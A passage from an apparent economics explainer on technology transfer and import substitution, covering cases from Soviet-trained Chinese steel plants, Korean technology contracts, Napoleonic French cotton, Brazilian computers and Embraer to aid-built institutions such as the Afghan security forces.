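Know-how also spread to neighbouring businesses. The suppliers and customers of trained plants became about 19% more productive than those of plants that had received only machinery, perhaps because the trained plants ran courses for technicians from related firms. By the late 1990s, counties with trained plants had 15.6% more technical schools per inhabitant than counties with machinery-only plants.

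### How far the comparison shows cause

The argument that training caused these differences depends on the plants having been similar beforehand. In the five years before the transfers, output and productivity followed similar trends in all three groups. The plants had similar numbers of workers and engineers, and planners had expected to send them equipment of similar value at about the same time. Officials would also have struggled to redirect help to plants they favoured, because each plant copied a particular Soviet one and the experts and translators had prepared for that plant.

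Giorcelli and Li looked for other explanations and found little support for them. The results hold when Manchuria, where Japan had built steelworks before the war, is excluded. Trained plants did not receive more state loans or larger allocations of materials, and local officials in their areas were no better educated or more experienced. The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's failed attempt at rapid industrialisation, was no less severe in the plants' counties.

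Chinese managers had reasons to exaggerate their output, so the data may be inflated. But the steel industry's association compiled these reports for internal use, other firms in the industry checked them, and customers knew how much steel they had received. Exaggeration alone could also explain the pattern only if it was worse at the trained plants and grew over four decades.

No plant received training without machinery, so the study shows what training adds to good equipment, but not what the same training would have achieved with old equipment. The study also comes from a command economy in which none of the 304 plants closed before 2000. In a market economy, some of the machinery-only plants might have gone bankrupt, and others might have caught up by hiring trained engineers away from neighbouring plants.

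The finding extends beyond steel. Across all the industries in the programme, firms with both kinds of help had 41.5% higher value added in 1985 than firms with only machinery, and 52.0% higher between 1998 and 2013. Whole regions fared less well. Heblich and colleagues, whose work Giorcelli and Li discuss, compared counties that hosted the projects with similar counties that planners had considered but not chosen. The host counties were ahead in the 1980s but had lost all of that lead by 2010, because they had specialised too narrowly and innovated less.

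### Compulsory joint ventures

Partners differ in how much they let the learner do. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, visited the steelworks at Anshan, he noted that Chinese experts ran the whole process, whereas British and American firms in India had never let Indians manage the most important parts. A government can try to make such access a condition of the deal, as China did when it invited foreign carmakers in.

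Chinese firms learned little from the first joint ventures. Foreign companies formed them in the 1980s largely to avoid a tariff of around 250%, and most of the work was assembling imported kits. In 1994 the government banned kit assembly, required the ventures to set up research centres and use local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50%. A foreign company had to have a Chinese partner to make cars in China, an arrangement economists call "quid pro quo", or technology in return for access to the market.

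In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024) studied whether the Chinese partners used what they learned in their own cars. They had data on faults and drivers' ratings for nearly every model made in China from 2001 to 2014. Over that period, the fault rate of domestic models fell by more than 75%. They had 65% more faults than joint-venture models at the start and 33% more at the end. These figures alone do not show what the ventures contributed, since the whole industry was improving.

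To isolate the contribution, Bai and colleagues looked at what each company was especially good at. BMW's venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) made fuel-efficient cars. If the partners were learning from their ventures, Brilliance's own models should have had relatively good engines and FAW's own models relatively good fuel economy. This pattern held on average. When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on the same aspect than other domestic cars. The resemblance was modest, about 17% as strong as that between two models from the same venture.

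The resemblance between partners' strengths appears even in ventures from the 1980s and 1990s, when most of the Chinese firms knew almost nothing about making passenger cars and had few strengths to match, so companies choosing partners with similar strengths probably doesn't explain it. The resemblance also appears between partners in different provinces, and consumer surveys gave little sign that the firms were designing similar cars for the same buyers.

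Very few patents passed from the ventures to other firms. Knowledge seems to have spread through workers who changed jobs and suppliers who sold parts to both sides. The resemblance also grew with the number of cars the venture had made, but not with the partner's own experience, which suggests the partner's staff learned by watching the venture at work.

In the published version of their study, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimate that affiliation with a foreign carmaker accounts for 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' own models. The figure is low partly because they compare these partners with other domestic carmakers, which leaves out anything both groups learned from foreign firms. If an engineer leaves Toyota's venture for a Chinese company with no foreign partner, and that company's cars improve, the measured benefit of having a partner shrinks even though China as a whole has learned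 more. The method also controls for each model's overall quality, so the results would show little of the gain if a partner learned to make every part of its cars equally better.

The 8.3% is therefore an estimate of what the ownership tie added, and the Chinese industry probably learned much more than that from foreign carmakers. Across industries, *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* finds that the ventures helped other Chinese firms in the same industry more than the extra competition hurt them. A government that wants know-how to spread may gain more from letting workers move freely and building up local suppliers than from an ownership rule. China lifted the cap on foreign ownership of carmakers in 2022. Bai and colleagues expect the change to do domestic firms little harm, and point out that foreign companies may bring better technology when they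 control the business and can protect what they know.

### Contracts that made the seller teach

South Korea mostly bought foreign know-how by contract and kept its factories under Korean ownership. Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, collected the 1,634 technology contracts that Korean firms signed with foreign companies between 1970 and 1982, more than half of them with Japanese sellers. About 95% provided blueprints or training, and the rest only licensed the use of a technology. The seller was responsible for making sure that the buyer could produce a specified product at a specified quality by a specified date. Its engineers taught Korean workers to design the process, build the production line and operate the equipment, which the buyer purchased separately.

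Some foreign companies signed contracts to sell technology to Korean firms and then cancelled, for reasons apparently unrelated to the buyer. Choi and Shim matched each of these buyers with similar firms whose contracts went ahead. Both groups had wanted the technology and found a willing seller, so the comparison removes much of the bias that would arise if abler firms were more likely to get contracts. Getting the technology raised a firm's sales by 61% and its revenue productivity by 101%. Revenue productivity measures the money a firm earns from its inputs, so part of that increase may reflect higher prices.

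Other firms nearby also gained. When the share of an industry's local firms that had foreign technology rose by one percentage point, sales at the firms without it rose by 2.7%. A local boom could have caused both changes. To address this, Choi and Shim used business groups' decisions about their factories in other regions, which predict adoption by the groups' local firms but should have little to do with local conditions. The same one-point rise made a firm 0.85 percentage points more likely to adopt new technology, an increase of about 14% over the average annual rate.

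A temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect because each firm's decision affects its neighbours. Suppose foreign technology costs a firm 100 and brings in 80, plus 1 for every percentage point of local firms that already have it. When no firm has it, none will buy it, because it would bring in only 80. A subsidy of 25 makes it worth buying, and once more than 20% of firms have it, the rest will buy it even if the subsidy ends. The region has then moved from one steady state, where it would have stayed without the subsidy, to another.

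The subsidy achieves this only when the technology's returns fall within a middle range. If the technology brought in 110 by itself, firms would buy it without a subsidy. If each percentage point of adopters added only 0.1, the technology would never bring in more than 90, and firms would stop buying it when the subsidy ended.

Choi and Shim estimate that South Korea was in the middle range. During its heavy-industry drive from 1973 to 1979, the government supported technology purchases with cheap foreign loans worth about 6% of what the adopting firms spent on inputs, or about 0.6% of GDP. In their model, this moved the economy to a more industrial steady state, with heavy manufacturing's share of GDP 27% higher and welfare 14.6% higher. The effects ranged from a 1.2% loss to an 83.8% gain across regions.

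The evidence for the steady states is less direct than that from cancelled contracts. Heavy manufacturing grew from 6% to 13% of GDP during the drive, and the country kept specialising in it afterwards, but the government was also building industrial estates and promoting exports. The model allows for other policies, but the estimated size of the permanent effect still depends on its assumptions.

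### How the seller sets its fee

Korean firms paid substantial sums for this help. In 1978 Samsung agreed to pay a Japanese company $800,000 for the know-how and licences to make colour televisions, and LG agreed to pay Hitachi $100,000 plus 3% of sales. A separate study, *From Adoption to Innovation* (Choi and Shim, 2024), extended the records to 8,346 contracts signed between 1970 and 1993. Where these contracts set a fixed fee, the fee averaged about a tenth of the buyer's yearly sales.

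Buyers that were further behind their sellers in productivity paid lower fees, even though their productivity grew faster after the deal. Among contracts in the same industry and year, a 1% increase in the buyer's productivity relative to the seller's was associated with a fixed fee about 0.45% higher. A firm with 40% of its seller's productivity would therefore pay a fixed fee about 36% higher than a firm with 20%. More advanced buyers may want newer and more expensive technology, which could explain some of this difference.

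In Choi and Shim's explanation, the seller charges for the competition it expects to face. Their model places firms on a ladder where each rung represents 5.6% higher productivity than the one below. In 1973 Japanese firms were on average about 17.5 rungs above Korean ones, which made them 2.6 times as productive. A firm's own research moves it up one rung at a time, wherever it starts. Buying technology can move it up several rungs at once, especially if it starts far below the seller, but never past the seller.

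Let G be the value to the buyer of moving up, and L the profit the seller expects to lose to a stronger competitor. No fee can satisfy both sides unless G is larger than L. If it is, they bargain, and without subsidies the fee is

F = (1 − b)G + bL,

where b is the buyer's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. The buyer is left with G − F, which equals b(G − L). Choi and Shim estimate b at 0.556, so the buyer keeps slightly more than half of the joint gain. The table applies this estimate to three hypothetical buyers.

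| Buyer's position | Buyer's gain (G) | Seller's loss (L) | Fee (F) | Left for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 100 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Closer | 90 | 60 | 73 | 17 |
| Almost level | 70 | 80 | No sale | None |

G falls because a buyer that is catching up has less left to copy. L rises because an improvement wins more customers when the two firms' costs are close. A modest improvement in a Korean television factory wins few customers if its sets cost far more to make than equally good Japanese ones, but it can win a great many if the costs are almost equal. The fall in G reduces the fee and the rise in L increases it, so the model allows fees to move either way. In the Korean contracts, the rise in L seems to have had the larger effect.

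If the government pays part of the fee for know-how, the buyer can afford more and the seller can charge more, so some of the subsidy goes abroad, and more of it does when the buyer's bargaining position is weaker. An import tariff tends to lower the fee, because the two firms compete less and the seller has less to lose by teaching the buyer. A foreign company facing a high tariff may even prefer selling its know-how for a fee to exporting its products.

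### The partner's rivals and its government

The fee covers the seller's own losses but not those of other companies in its country. If one American manufacturer shares its methods with a Chinese partner, that partner may later take customers from a different American manufacturer, which had no say in the deal. The University of Texas at Austin's *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China* (2025) explains that firms can therefore share more technology than is good for their country, even though each venture profits the firm that forms it.

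Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* that in industries with more joint ventures in China, Chinese firms gained from the spread of knowledge while firms in the United States did worse. In their model, large American companies benefited, but smaller ones lost and workers' real wages fell, and a ban on joint ventures from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2%.

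A learner benefits when sellers ignore these wider losses, because the sellers will then agree to deals that their own government might not want. The same losses give that government a reason to intervene. Choi and Shim simulated a foreign ban on technology sales to South Korea and found that it would have reduced Korean welfare by 6.7% and raised the foreign country's by 4.6%. The foreign country would gain at first from weaker competition, but it would later lose some of this gain because a poorer South Korea would buy fewer of its exports and have less technology to sell back.

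### From borrowing to research

As fees rise and there is less left to copy, a learner eventually gets more from spending on its own research than on foreign technology. *From Imitator to Innovator* (Shim, 2025) recommends that governments subsidise the adoption of foreign technology first and shift to research as the gains from adoption shrink. The Korean government roughly followed this course in its tax policy. It introduced tax relief on fees for foreign technology in 1966, added a 10% tax credit for research in 1982, and raised the credit to 15% in 1990 and 25% in 2009. It phased out the relief on foreign technology, ending it in 2010.

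The newest version of the fee study, Choi and Shim (2026), estimates how the sources of Korean productivity growth changed between 1973 and 2023. Foreign technology contracts fell from 31% of growth to 5%, while Korean firms' own research rose from 2% to 24%. The government's shift in subsidies raised welfare by 6.2%. Contracts and research together account for only about a third of growth at the start and 29% at the end. Firms can also learn without paying, for example by taking a competitor's product apart. In the 2024 version, research rose from 8% of growth to 74%, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

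Estimates of when to switch to research vary even more. In an earlier dissertation version, Shim (2023) put the best year at 1985, when Korea's GDP reached 55% of Japan's. But in the 2024 version, the best policy moves towards research only in 2003, about two decades after the government began to subsidise it. A government could not safely pick a date from these models, but it could watch for conditions that make switching worthwhile, such as smaller gains from each new contract, higher fees, and sellers who no longer want to sell.

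The model also treats buying technology and doing research as separate activities. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, a firm that does its own research gets more out of the technology it buys, so research deserves some support well before the switch, even while it produces few inventions. The trained Chinese steel plants learned to do research while their Soviet machines were still among the best in the world. That ability became essential about ten years later, when the machines were obsolete and China could not buy replacements abroad.

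## Import substitution that succeeded and failed

Teaching passes on only part of the know-how a factory needs, and workers learn the rest through practice. A new factory may get little practice if its customers can buy better and cheaper goods from an experienced foreign competitor. Many governments have therefore tried import substitution, which means replacing imports with domestic production, usually with the help of tariffs or quotas. Some protected industries became competitive, while others cost buyers a great deal and never caught up.

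### The infant-industry argument and its tests

Alexander Hamilton argued in 1791 that young American manufacturers needed temporary help against established European ones, and the German economist Friedrich List made a similar case in 1841. Economists call this the infant-industry argument. John Stuart Mill, usually a free trader, accepted it in 1848 for industries that suited the country, provided they would eventually survive without protection. Later in the century, the Irish economist Charles Bastable added the stricter condition that the gains from the mature industry must make up for what the country lost while protecting it.

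An industry that passes Mill's test can still fail Bastable's. Suppose a country makes its first thousand machines for $100 each, and the cost falls by 20% each time the total number it has made doubles. A machine then costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51.20 after three. If imported machines cost $60, the industry still needs protection after two doublings but can compete without it after three, so it passes Mill's test.

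Passing Bastable's test depends on how long this takes and what else the country could have done with the money. If the country uses 1,000 machines a year and makes them all itself, it reaches the third doubling in the eighth year. Over the first four years it pays about $74,000 more than imports would have cost. From the fifth year its own machines are cheaper, and the savings make up the loss in year 13. If the money could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, this takes until year 21, and at 15% it never happens. A country with a larger market, using 4,000 machines a year, would reach the third doubling in two years.

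So far the foreign price has stayed at $60. The last column of the table shows what happens if it also falls by 20% each time the protected industry's total output doubles.

| Doublings of total output | Domestic cost | Foreign price, fixed | Foreign price, falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| 1 | $80.00 | $60.00 | $48.00 |
| 2 | $64.00 | $60.00 | $38.40 |
| 3 | $51.20 | $60.00 | $30.72 |
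| 6 | $26.21 | $60.00 | $15.73 |

When the import price is falling too, the domestic machine always costs two-thirds more than the imported one, however long the protection lasts. After six doublings of cumulative output, the industry has cut its costs by almost three-quarters, but buyers would still switch to imports if the tariff ended. A real industry may do even worse, because with steady sales each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, while the foreign price may keep falling every year. China has found this in trying to replace imported AI chips.

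An industry that passes both tests may still not need government help, because a firm that expects to be profitable in eight years could borrow to cover its early losses. Economists usually give two reasons why it might not borrow. Lenders may refuse to wait that long, or the firm may expect competitors to copy what it learns and hire away the workers it trains. But the American economist Robert Baldwin pointed out in 1969 that a tariff may not solve the second problem, because it raises the prices copiers can charge as much as the pioneer's. Subsidising production or training can also cost the country less than a tariff, since buyers can still get the machines at the world price.

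### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

Governments usually choose which industries to protect, so a protected industry that succeeds may have been promising anyway. During the Napoleonic Wars, part of the French cotton industry received protection more or less by accident.

In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France spun about the same amount of cotton. British inventors then mechanised spinning, and by 1790 Britain had roughly 18,000 spinning jennies, an early spinning machine, while France had 900. France sent spies to copy the designs and paid British mechanics to move there, but Britain banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, so few French spinners could learn from experienced people. Early in the wars between the two countries, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

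In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the European continent. His troops guarded the French coast well, so smugglers sent British yarn through Gothenburg and the island of Helgoland in the north or Gibraltar and Malta in the south, and then overland. This hardly changed the cost of reaching southern France, but yarn for northern France, once a short voyage from London, now had to travel a very long route.

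In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2015) used shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each French département, or administrative district, before and during the blockade. On average, the journey grew from the equivalent of 379 kilometres overland to 1,055. Juhász then compared départements where it grew a lot with those where it grew less.

The number of mechanical spindles in the French Empire rose from about 380,000 in 1803 to 1.4 million in 1812, and grew most where British yarn had become hardest to get. The two largest spinning districts had been near Lyon, but by 1812 they were on or near the Channel coast. Some southern firms went bankrupt. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, did not shift in the same way, so a general boom in the north probably does not explain the change. Napoleon was not favouring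 cotton either. He disliked relying on an imported raw material, taxed raw cotton heavily, and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax.

The machines of the time wore out in about ten years, so they cannot explain a lead that lasted for generations. For each extra spindle a district had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Spinning firms in these districts also produced more per worker in 1840. The benefit to the wider local economy faded sooner. These districts had higher industrial output per person in 1860 but no longer had a clear lead by 1896, and the published version, Juhász (2018), reports the same pattern.

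France put tariffs on British cotton goods after the wars, so this is not quite the test Mill had in mind. The north's long lead over the south shows that early practice had lasting effects, but not that northern spinners could match British prices. Exports are better evidence of that, since a French tariff cannot help a French firm sell abroad. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars but became a net exporter, and by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports. Whether the industry passed Bastable's test is unknown, because the study does not add up what French buyers lost by paying more for yarn.

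Juhász also stresses that much of the French Empire already had what mechanised spinning required, and that protection may achieve little in places that lack it. *Testing the infant-industry argument* (Smith, 2018) reports two further cautions from an interview with Juhász. Multinational companies can now move technology and staff between countries much more easily, so a country may be able to catch up without protection. The infant-industry argument also applies only to countries behind the frontier, meaning the best capability anywhere at the time. It would be hard to argue, for example, that American steelmakers struggle because they never had a chance to learn.

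### South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive

After President Richard Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support, President Park Chung-hee's government decided that South Korea needed the materials and machinery to arm itself. In 1973 it launched a drive to build up six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The World Bank had helped to block an early steel mill, arguing that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel and so would do better to make other things and buy its steel abroad.

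The government relied mainly on cheap credit. Interest rates on its policy loans were about five percentage points lower than on ordinary loans, and key industries also received tax breaks. These industries were exempt from about 80% of the duty on imported inputs, while tariffs on the goods they made were lower on average than for other industries. Korean firms could therefore buy the best foreign machines and materials while they learned, and the technology contracts they were signing obliged foreign sellers to teach them.

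Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the chosen industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The two groups' output grew at similar rates before 1973. Afterwards, the chosen industries' output was on average 128% higher than expected from the comparison, and output per worker was 17% higher. Their prices were almost 10% lower, which suggests that firms were passing on some of the gains from learning and new equipment. Firms that only had a captive market would have had little reason to lower prices.

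Park's assassination in 1979 ended the drive abruptly, and his successors dismantled most of the support. The chosen industries kept their lead in output through 1986, when the data end, and they did better in export markets after the drive than during it. Lane measures export performance with an index that divides a product's share of Korean exports by its share of world exports. If steel makes up 6% of Korea's exports and 4% of the world's, its index is 1.5. Any value above 1 means the country specialises in the product. Before 1973 the chosen industries averaged only 0.4. The drive raised a product's chance of passing 1 by about eleven percentage points, and the effect was strongest in the 1980s, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of it.

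The evidence on efficiency is weaker. In the early 1980s, plants in the chosen industries were between 0% and 6% more productive than other plants, depending on the estimation method. Their costs also fell faster as they gained experience, but Lane presents this only as a correlation.

Other Korean firms benefited if they bought from the chosen industries. Among industries outside the drive, each additional percentage point of inputs that came from the chosen ones was associated with about 4.4% more output. Firms that sold to the chosen industries did not see the same benefit, probably because their customers could import instead. An early summary of this research, VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* (2017), reported that these suppliers had shrunk, while the 2025 version finds no clear effect on their output. In either case, the policy put building good steelworks and shipyards ahead of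 protecting all their suppliers.

The chosen industries seem to pass Mill's test fairly clearly, since they kept growing and exporting after most of the help had stopped. Lane does not attempt Bastable's test. The study leaves out the drive's large cost and does not estimate whether the country as a whole was better off.

### From imported refrigerators to imported compressors

Latin American governments began replacing imports on a large scale in the 1930s, mostly starting with finished consumer goods. Economist Albert Hirschman's *The Political Economy of Import-Substituting Industrialization in Latin America* (1968) describes how factories first assembled or finished goods from imported materials and parts, and how some countries then worked backwards towards making the parts and machinery. Starting with the final stage was easy because customers already wanted the product and foreign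 companies would sell a complete set of proven equipment.

It also moved dependence from finished goods to machinery and parts. A country that used to import refrigerators now imported compressors, sheet steel and the presses to shape it. This could leave the country more exposed than before to a shortage of foreign currency. A family can keep an old refrigerator for another year, but a factory with no compressors has to stop work and may lay off its staff. By the withdrawal test, the country had almost no capacity of its own once the stock of compressors ran out, even if every refrigerator in the shops carried a local brand.

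Hirschman hoped that each new factory would create a market for local suppliers, but he saw that factory owners often opposed local production of their parts. They worried that local parts would be worse, more expensive or late. Tariffs gave them another reason. Suppose a refrigerator sells for $100 on the world market and contains $80 of parts, so assembly adds $20 of value. With a 30% tariff on refrigerators and none on parts, a local assembler can charge $130, pay $80 for parts and keep $50, which is 150% more than an assembler earns at world prices. Economists call this increase the effective rate of protection. If the government then puts a 30% tariff on parts to encourage a local parts industry, the parts cost $104 and the assembler keeps only $26, so it has a strong reason to lobby against this next stage of import substitution.

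Korea's factories also used many imported parts and machines, so imported inputs cannot be the whole problem. But Korea exported much of what it made, which earned the foreign currency to pay for those inputs. A refrigerator factory that sells only at home spends foreign currency without earning any. Korea also directed most of its support to steel, chemicals and machinery, the goods that Latin American assemblers were trying to keep importing.

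### Brazil's computers

From the mid-1970s, Brazil tried to build a computer industry by reserving its small-computer market for Brazilian-owned firms. The policy partly worked. Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* describes how Brazil became a major manufacturer of microcomputers while many still regarded it as part of the Third World. Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* credits Brazilian officials with persuading the country's banks and industrial groups to invest, encouraging local technical capacity, and limiting the influence of foreign computer companies for more than a decade.

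Brazil's protection of its microcomputer industry was expensive for buyers. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) compared Brazilian microcomputers with those sold abroad. Because the machines differed, it used a hedonic method, which estimates how much each feature, such as speed or memory, adds to the price. For a given price, Brazilian buyers typically got a machine three to five years behind the international market. Luzio and Greenstein estimated the loss to buyers at nearly 20% of the country's spending on microcomputers. Many of these buyers were businesses, so protecting one industry raised costs in others.

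The Brazilian firms learned quickly. Macmillan's *Computer Prices in the United States and Brazil, 1982–1992*, a textbook chart based on the same research, shows the price of computing power falling very rapidly in both countries, but by more in the United States. The last column of the learning-curve table shows a similar pattern, except that its gap stays proportionally the same, whereas Brazil was improving more slowly than its competitors. Comparing only Brazilian computers from 1982 and 1990 would have made the policy look very successful.

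Fernando Collor's government began to open the market in 1990, and many local manufacturers then closed or turned to assembling foreign designs. *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil* (Batista, 2010) calls Brazil's reputation for policies aimed at particular industries "dreadful" and gives electronics as a good example.

The policy looks somewhat better as a way to gain independence. If foreign companies had stopped selling computers to Brazil in 1988, it would have had engineers and factories that could make machines a few years behind the best. A government that thought an embargo likely might have considered that protection worth a 20% loss. But the factories used imported chips, so they would have protected Brazil much better against a ban on computers than against a ban on their components.

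### Embraer

In the same decades Brazil built an aircraft manufacturer, Embraer, that became one of the largest in the world. The air force had opened an engineering school, the Aeronautics Institute of Technology, in 1950, with help from professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the government founded Embraer in 1969, it could draw on almost twenty years of graduates.

Embraer concentrated on designing and assembling aircraft, and bought engines and much of the electronics from abroad. It learned production methods by building an Italian military jet under licence, and later light aircraft designed by the American company Piper. The Brazilian government helped by raising the tariff on imported light aircraft and ordering planes for the air force, but Brazil alone bought too few aircraft to sustain the company. Embraer's first airliner, the Bandeirante, was a small propeller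 plane, a type the biggest manufacturers had largely neglected, and it sold to regional airlines in the United States and Europe. To make those sales, Embraer had to satisfy foreign safety regulators and customers who could easily buy something else.

Embraer nearly failed around 1990, and the government privatised it in 1994. A new regional jet then revived it. The company therefore seems to have met Mill's condition, although its customers still received subsidised export credit. The World Trade Organization ruled some of that credit illegal in 1999 after a complaint from Canada. Bastable's condition is harder to assess, because one would have to count decades of public spending on the school, the company and its military orders.

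Embraer designed aircraft that sold around the world, but it still relied on foreign parts, so Brazil could not always decide who bought its planes. In 2006 the United States stopped Embraer from selling military planes to Venezuela by refusing to license the American components inside them.

### Comparing the four industries

The table compares the four cases on five conditions that economists often consider important.

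| | French cotton | Korean heavy industry | Brazilian computers | Embraer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign inputs | Raw cotton, at high prices | Mostly exempt from duty | Parts restricted by licence | Engines and electronics bought abroad |
| Pressure to export | Little at first | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| End of protection | Unplanned, and tariffs followed | Unplanned, in 1979 | Set by law for 1992 | Privatised in 1994, with some help afterwards |
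| Market | The French Empire | Small at home, large abroad | Mostly Brazil | Mostly abroad |
| Speed of the frontier | Fast | Slow in steel and ships, faster in electronics | Very fast | Fairly slow |

Economists often advise governments to announce a credible end date for protection, so that firms know they must improve. The advice is sensible, but these cases do little to support it. Nobody in Korea in 1973 expected the drive to end with an assassination six years later, and French spinners could not have known when Napoleon would fall. Brazil's computer makers did have an end date, because a 1984 law limited the reserved market to eight years, but they still failed to catch up. They may not have believed the date, or eight years may have been too short in such a fast-moving industry.

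Pressure to export fits the outcomes better. Korea wanted heavy industry to provide half of its exports by 1980, and reached that target by 1983. A tariff at home doesn't protect a firm's sales abroad, so an exporter finds out early whether it is falling behind. Exporting also speeds up learning by enlarging the market, and it pays for imported inputs. French cotton is a partial exception, because its spinners developed by selling at home. Many new firms entered that industry, and competition among them may have had a similar effect.

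Computers improved so quickly that Brazil's task in that industry was much harder than Embraer's, since a well-designed small airliner can sell for many years. But the speed of progress alone doesn't decide whether import substitution succeeds. British spinners had also been improving very quickly, and at one point the price of their finest yarn fell tenfold in about ten years. French firms still found a place in the market, perhaps because they could build and run the new machines cheaply, mostly by hand.

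Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matters most, especially because several of the conditions tend to occur together. But the two Brazilian industries operated under the same government for much of the period and had very different results, so it is difficult to blame the failure in computers on Brazilian officials in general, or to conclude that import substitution could not work in Latin America.

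### Did the policy cause the success?

Economists have disagreed for decades about how to tell whether protection works. Anne Krueger and Baran Tuncer proposed a simple check in *An Empirical Test of the Infant Industry Argument* (1982). If protection helps industries learn, costs should fall faster in more protected industries than in less protected ones. They found no such tendency in Turkish manufacturing from 1963 to 1976. In 1994 Ann Harrison applied formal statistical tests to their evidence and found that greater protection was associated with faster productivity growth.

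Neither result shows whether protection helped Turkey. The comparison could be biased in either direction, because a government may protect its weakest industries or its most promising ones. Even if protected industries did improve faster than other Turkish ones, they may not have been gaining on foreign competitors. Krueger and Tuncer's check is best seen as a minimum requirement, because an industry has little chance of repaying the cost of protection unless it learns faster under it, and even then it may never do so.

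Some economists doubt that Korea's industrial policy worked well, and Lane reviews their research. Lee found in 1996 that Korean industries with more protection had slower productivity growth. Yoo argued in 1990 that the heavy industry drive may have held back Korea's exports compared with those of similar economies. Pack and Noland doubted that the government had picked industries whose growth would do much for other industries. Lane answers part of this criticism by comparing Korea with other countries at a similar level of development. The products Korea targeted were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to become export specialities than the same products elsewhere, so rising incomes alone don't explain the growth of these industries. Firms that bought Korean steel and chemicals also gained, which counts against the claim that the drive did little for other industries.

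A harder problem is that comparing chosen industries with the rest shows only the difference between them. Suppose the chosen industries triple their output while the others grow by half. If the others would have doubled without the drive, because they would have received more credit, part of the difference is their loss rather than the chosen industries' gain. Lane finds that investment in the other industries did not fall, which rules out the worst case, but it might have risen faster without the drive. Only a model of the whole economy, such as Choi and Shim's, can estimate what the country gained overall.

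Other governments may also find the policy hard to copy. Korea's leaders believed the country's survival was at stake, and Lane argues that they chose industries for military and economic reasons, not because businessmen had lobbied for them. A government under less pressure may find it easier to keep supporting a failing industry than to let it close, and the industry's owners will have the money and the motive to ask for more time.

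## Institutions built with aid, advisers and contractors

Even the Brazilian computer makers that failed had to build their own machines. By contrast, when a donor helps a poorer country build an army, a health service or a budget office, its advisers and contractors often do part of the daily work themselves, in the hope that local staff will learn to take over. The service improves quickly, but the staff get practice only in the tasks the outsiders leave to them. A public body that gives some of its work to an AI system is in a similar position.

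### Why outsiders keep doing the work

Advisers usually have to show results during their own posting, and doing a task is quicker than teaching it. Suppose an adviser can write a ministry's monthly supply plan in two days, while teaching a local officer to write it takes five days a month for six months, or 30 days. The adviser could write 15 monthly plans in that time, so an adviser on a one-year posting saves time by not teaching. Each successor has the same incentive. If none of them teaches, the advisers will have spent 240 days on the plan after ten postings, and nobody in the ministry will be able to write it.

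Donors can also weaken an institution by hiring its best people. If a donor's project office pays three times a ministry's salary, it will attract the ministry's best accountants, and the ministry's bookkeeping will get worse. Each donor has little reason to stop, because its project gets the full benefit of a good accountant while all the donors who work with the ministry share the damage. Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman modelled this problem in 2007. They found that the quality of government administration had declined more where many donors each provided a small share of the aid. The accountants' skills stay in the country, though, so a government with enough money could hire them back when the project closes.

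Aid may also change whom a country's leaders try to please. A minister whose clinics run on a foreign grant has to satisfy the officials who renew it, and has less to fear from dissatisfied patients or taxpayers. *Aid Dependence and Governance* (2000) argues that large amounts of aid over long periods can reduce accountability, fragment the budget and weaken efforts to collect taxes. It attributes these effects to incentives, which governments and donors do not always follow.

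### Copied form without function

In *Looking Like a State* (2012), Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews ask how countries can spend so long in development programmes and gain so little ability to govern. Part of their answer is "isomorphic mimicry", in which a state copies the outward form of working institutions and so hides that its own don't work. The idea comes from biology, where a harmless fly may escape being eaten because it looks like a wasp. A government can pass a procurement law and open an anti-corruption office within a year or two. A donor can easily check that they exist, but needs much longer to find out whether officials obey the law.

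The other part is "premature load bearing", or expecting a new institution to do a full-sized job before it is ready. A new tax office might learn a lot from assessing 200 large companies. If it has to assess two million households in its first year, its staff will probably start inventing figures, and the politicians who supported the reform may give up on it. Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* notes that consultants add to this pressure by encouraging hasty changes.

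To avoid calling an institution a copy merely because it failed, an evaluator can test before any failure whether it does its job, for example by sending an ordinary application through an office to see what happens to it.

### The Afghan security forces

From 2002 the United States allocated nearly $90 billion to the Afghan army, air force and police, aiming to make them self-sustaining. In August 2021 the Taliban captured 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US office that audited the spending, investigated the collapse. Its report, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), describes an army in which Afghans did most of the fighting but relied on foreigners for much of the support they needed to fight.

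| Function | Foreign role | After the help shrank or ended |
|---|---|---|
| Air attack | 7,423 US airstrikes in 2019 | 1,631 in 2020, almost half of them before the February withdrawal deal |
| Aircraft maintenance | Contractors did at least 60% of the work on most types | 60% of Black Hawk helicopters out of action within months, according to an Afghan general |
| Supplies | Contractors controlled the inventory database | Afghan officials had almost no way to see what was in the depots |
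| Commando missions | US advisers helped with planning and protected rest periods | Army commanders kept units in the field beyond the 72 hours they had supplies for |

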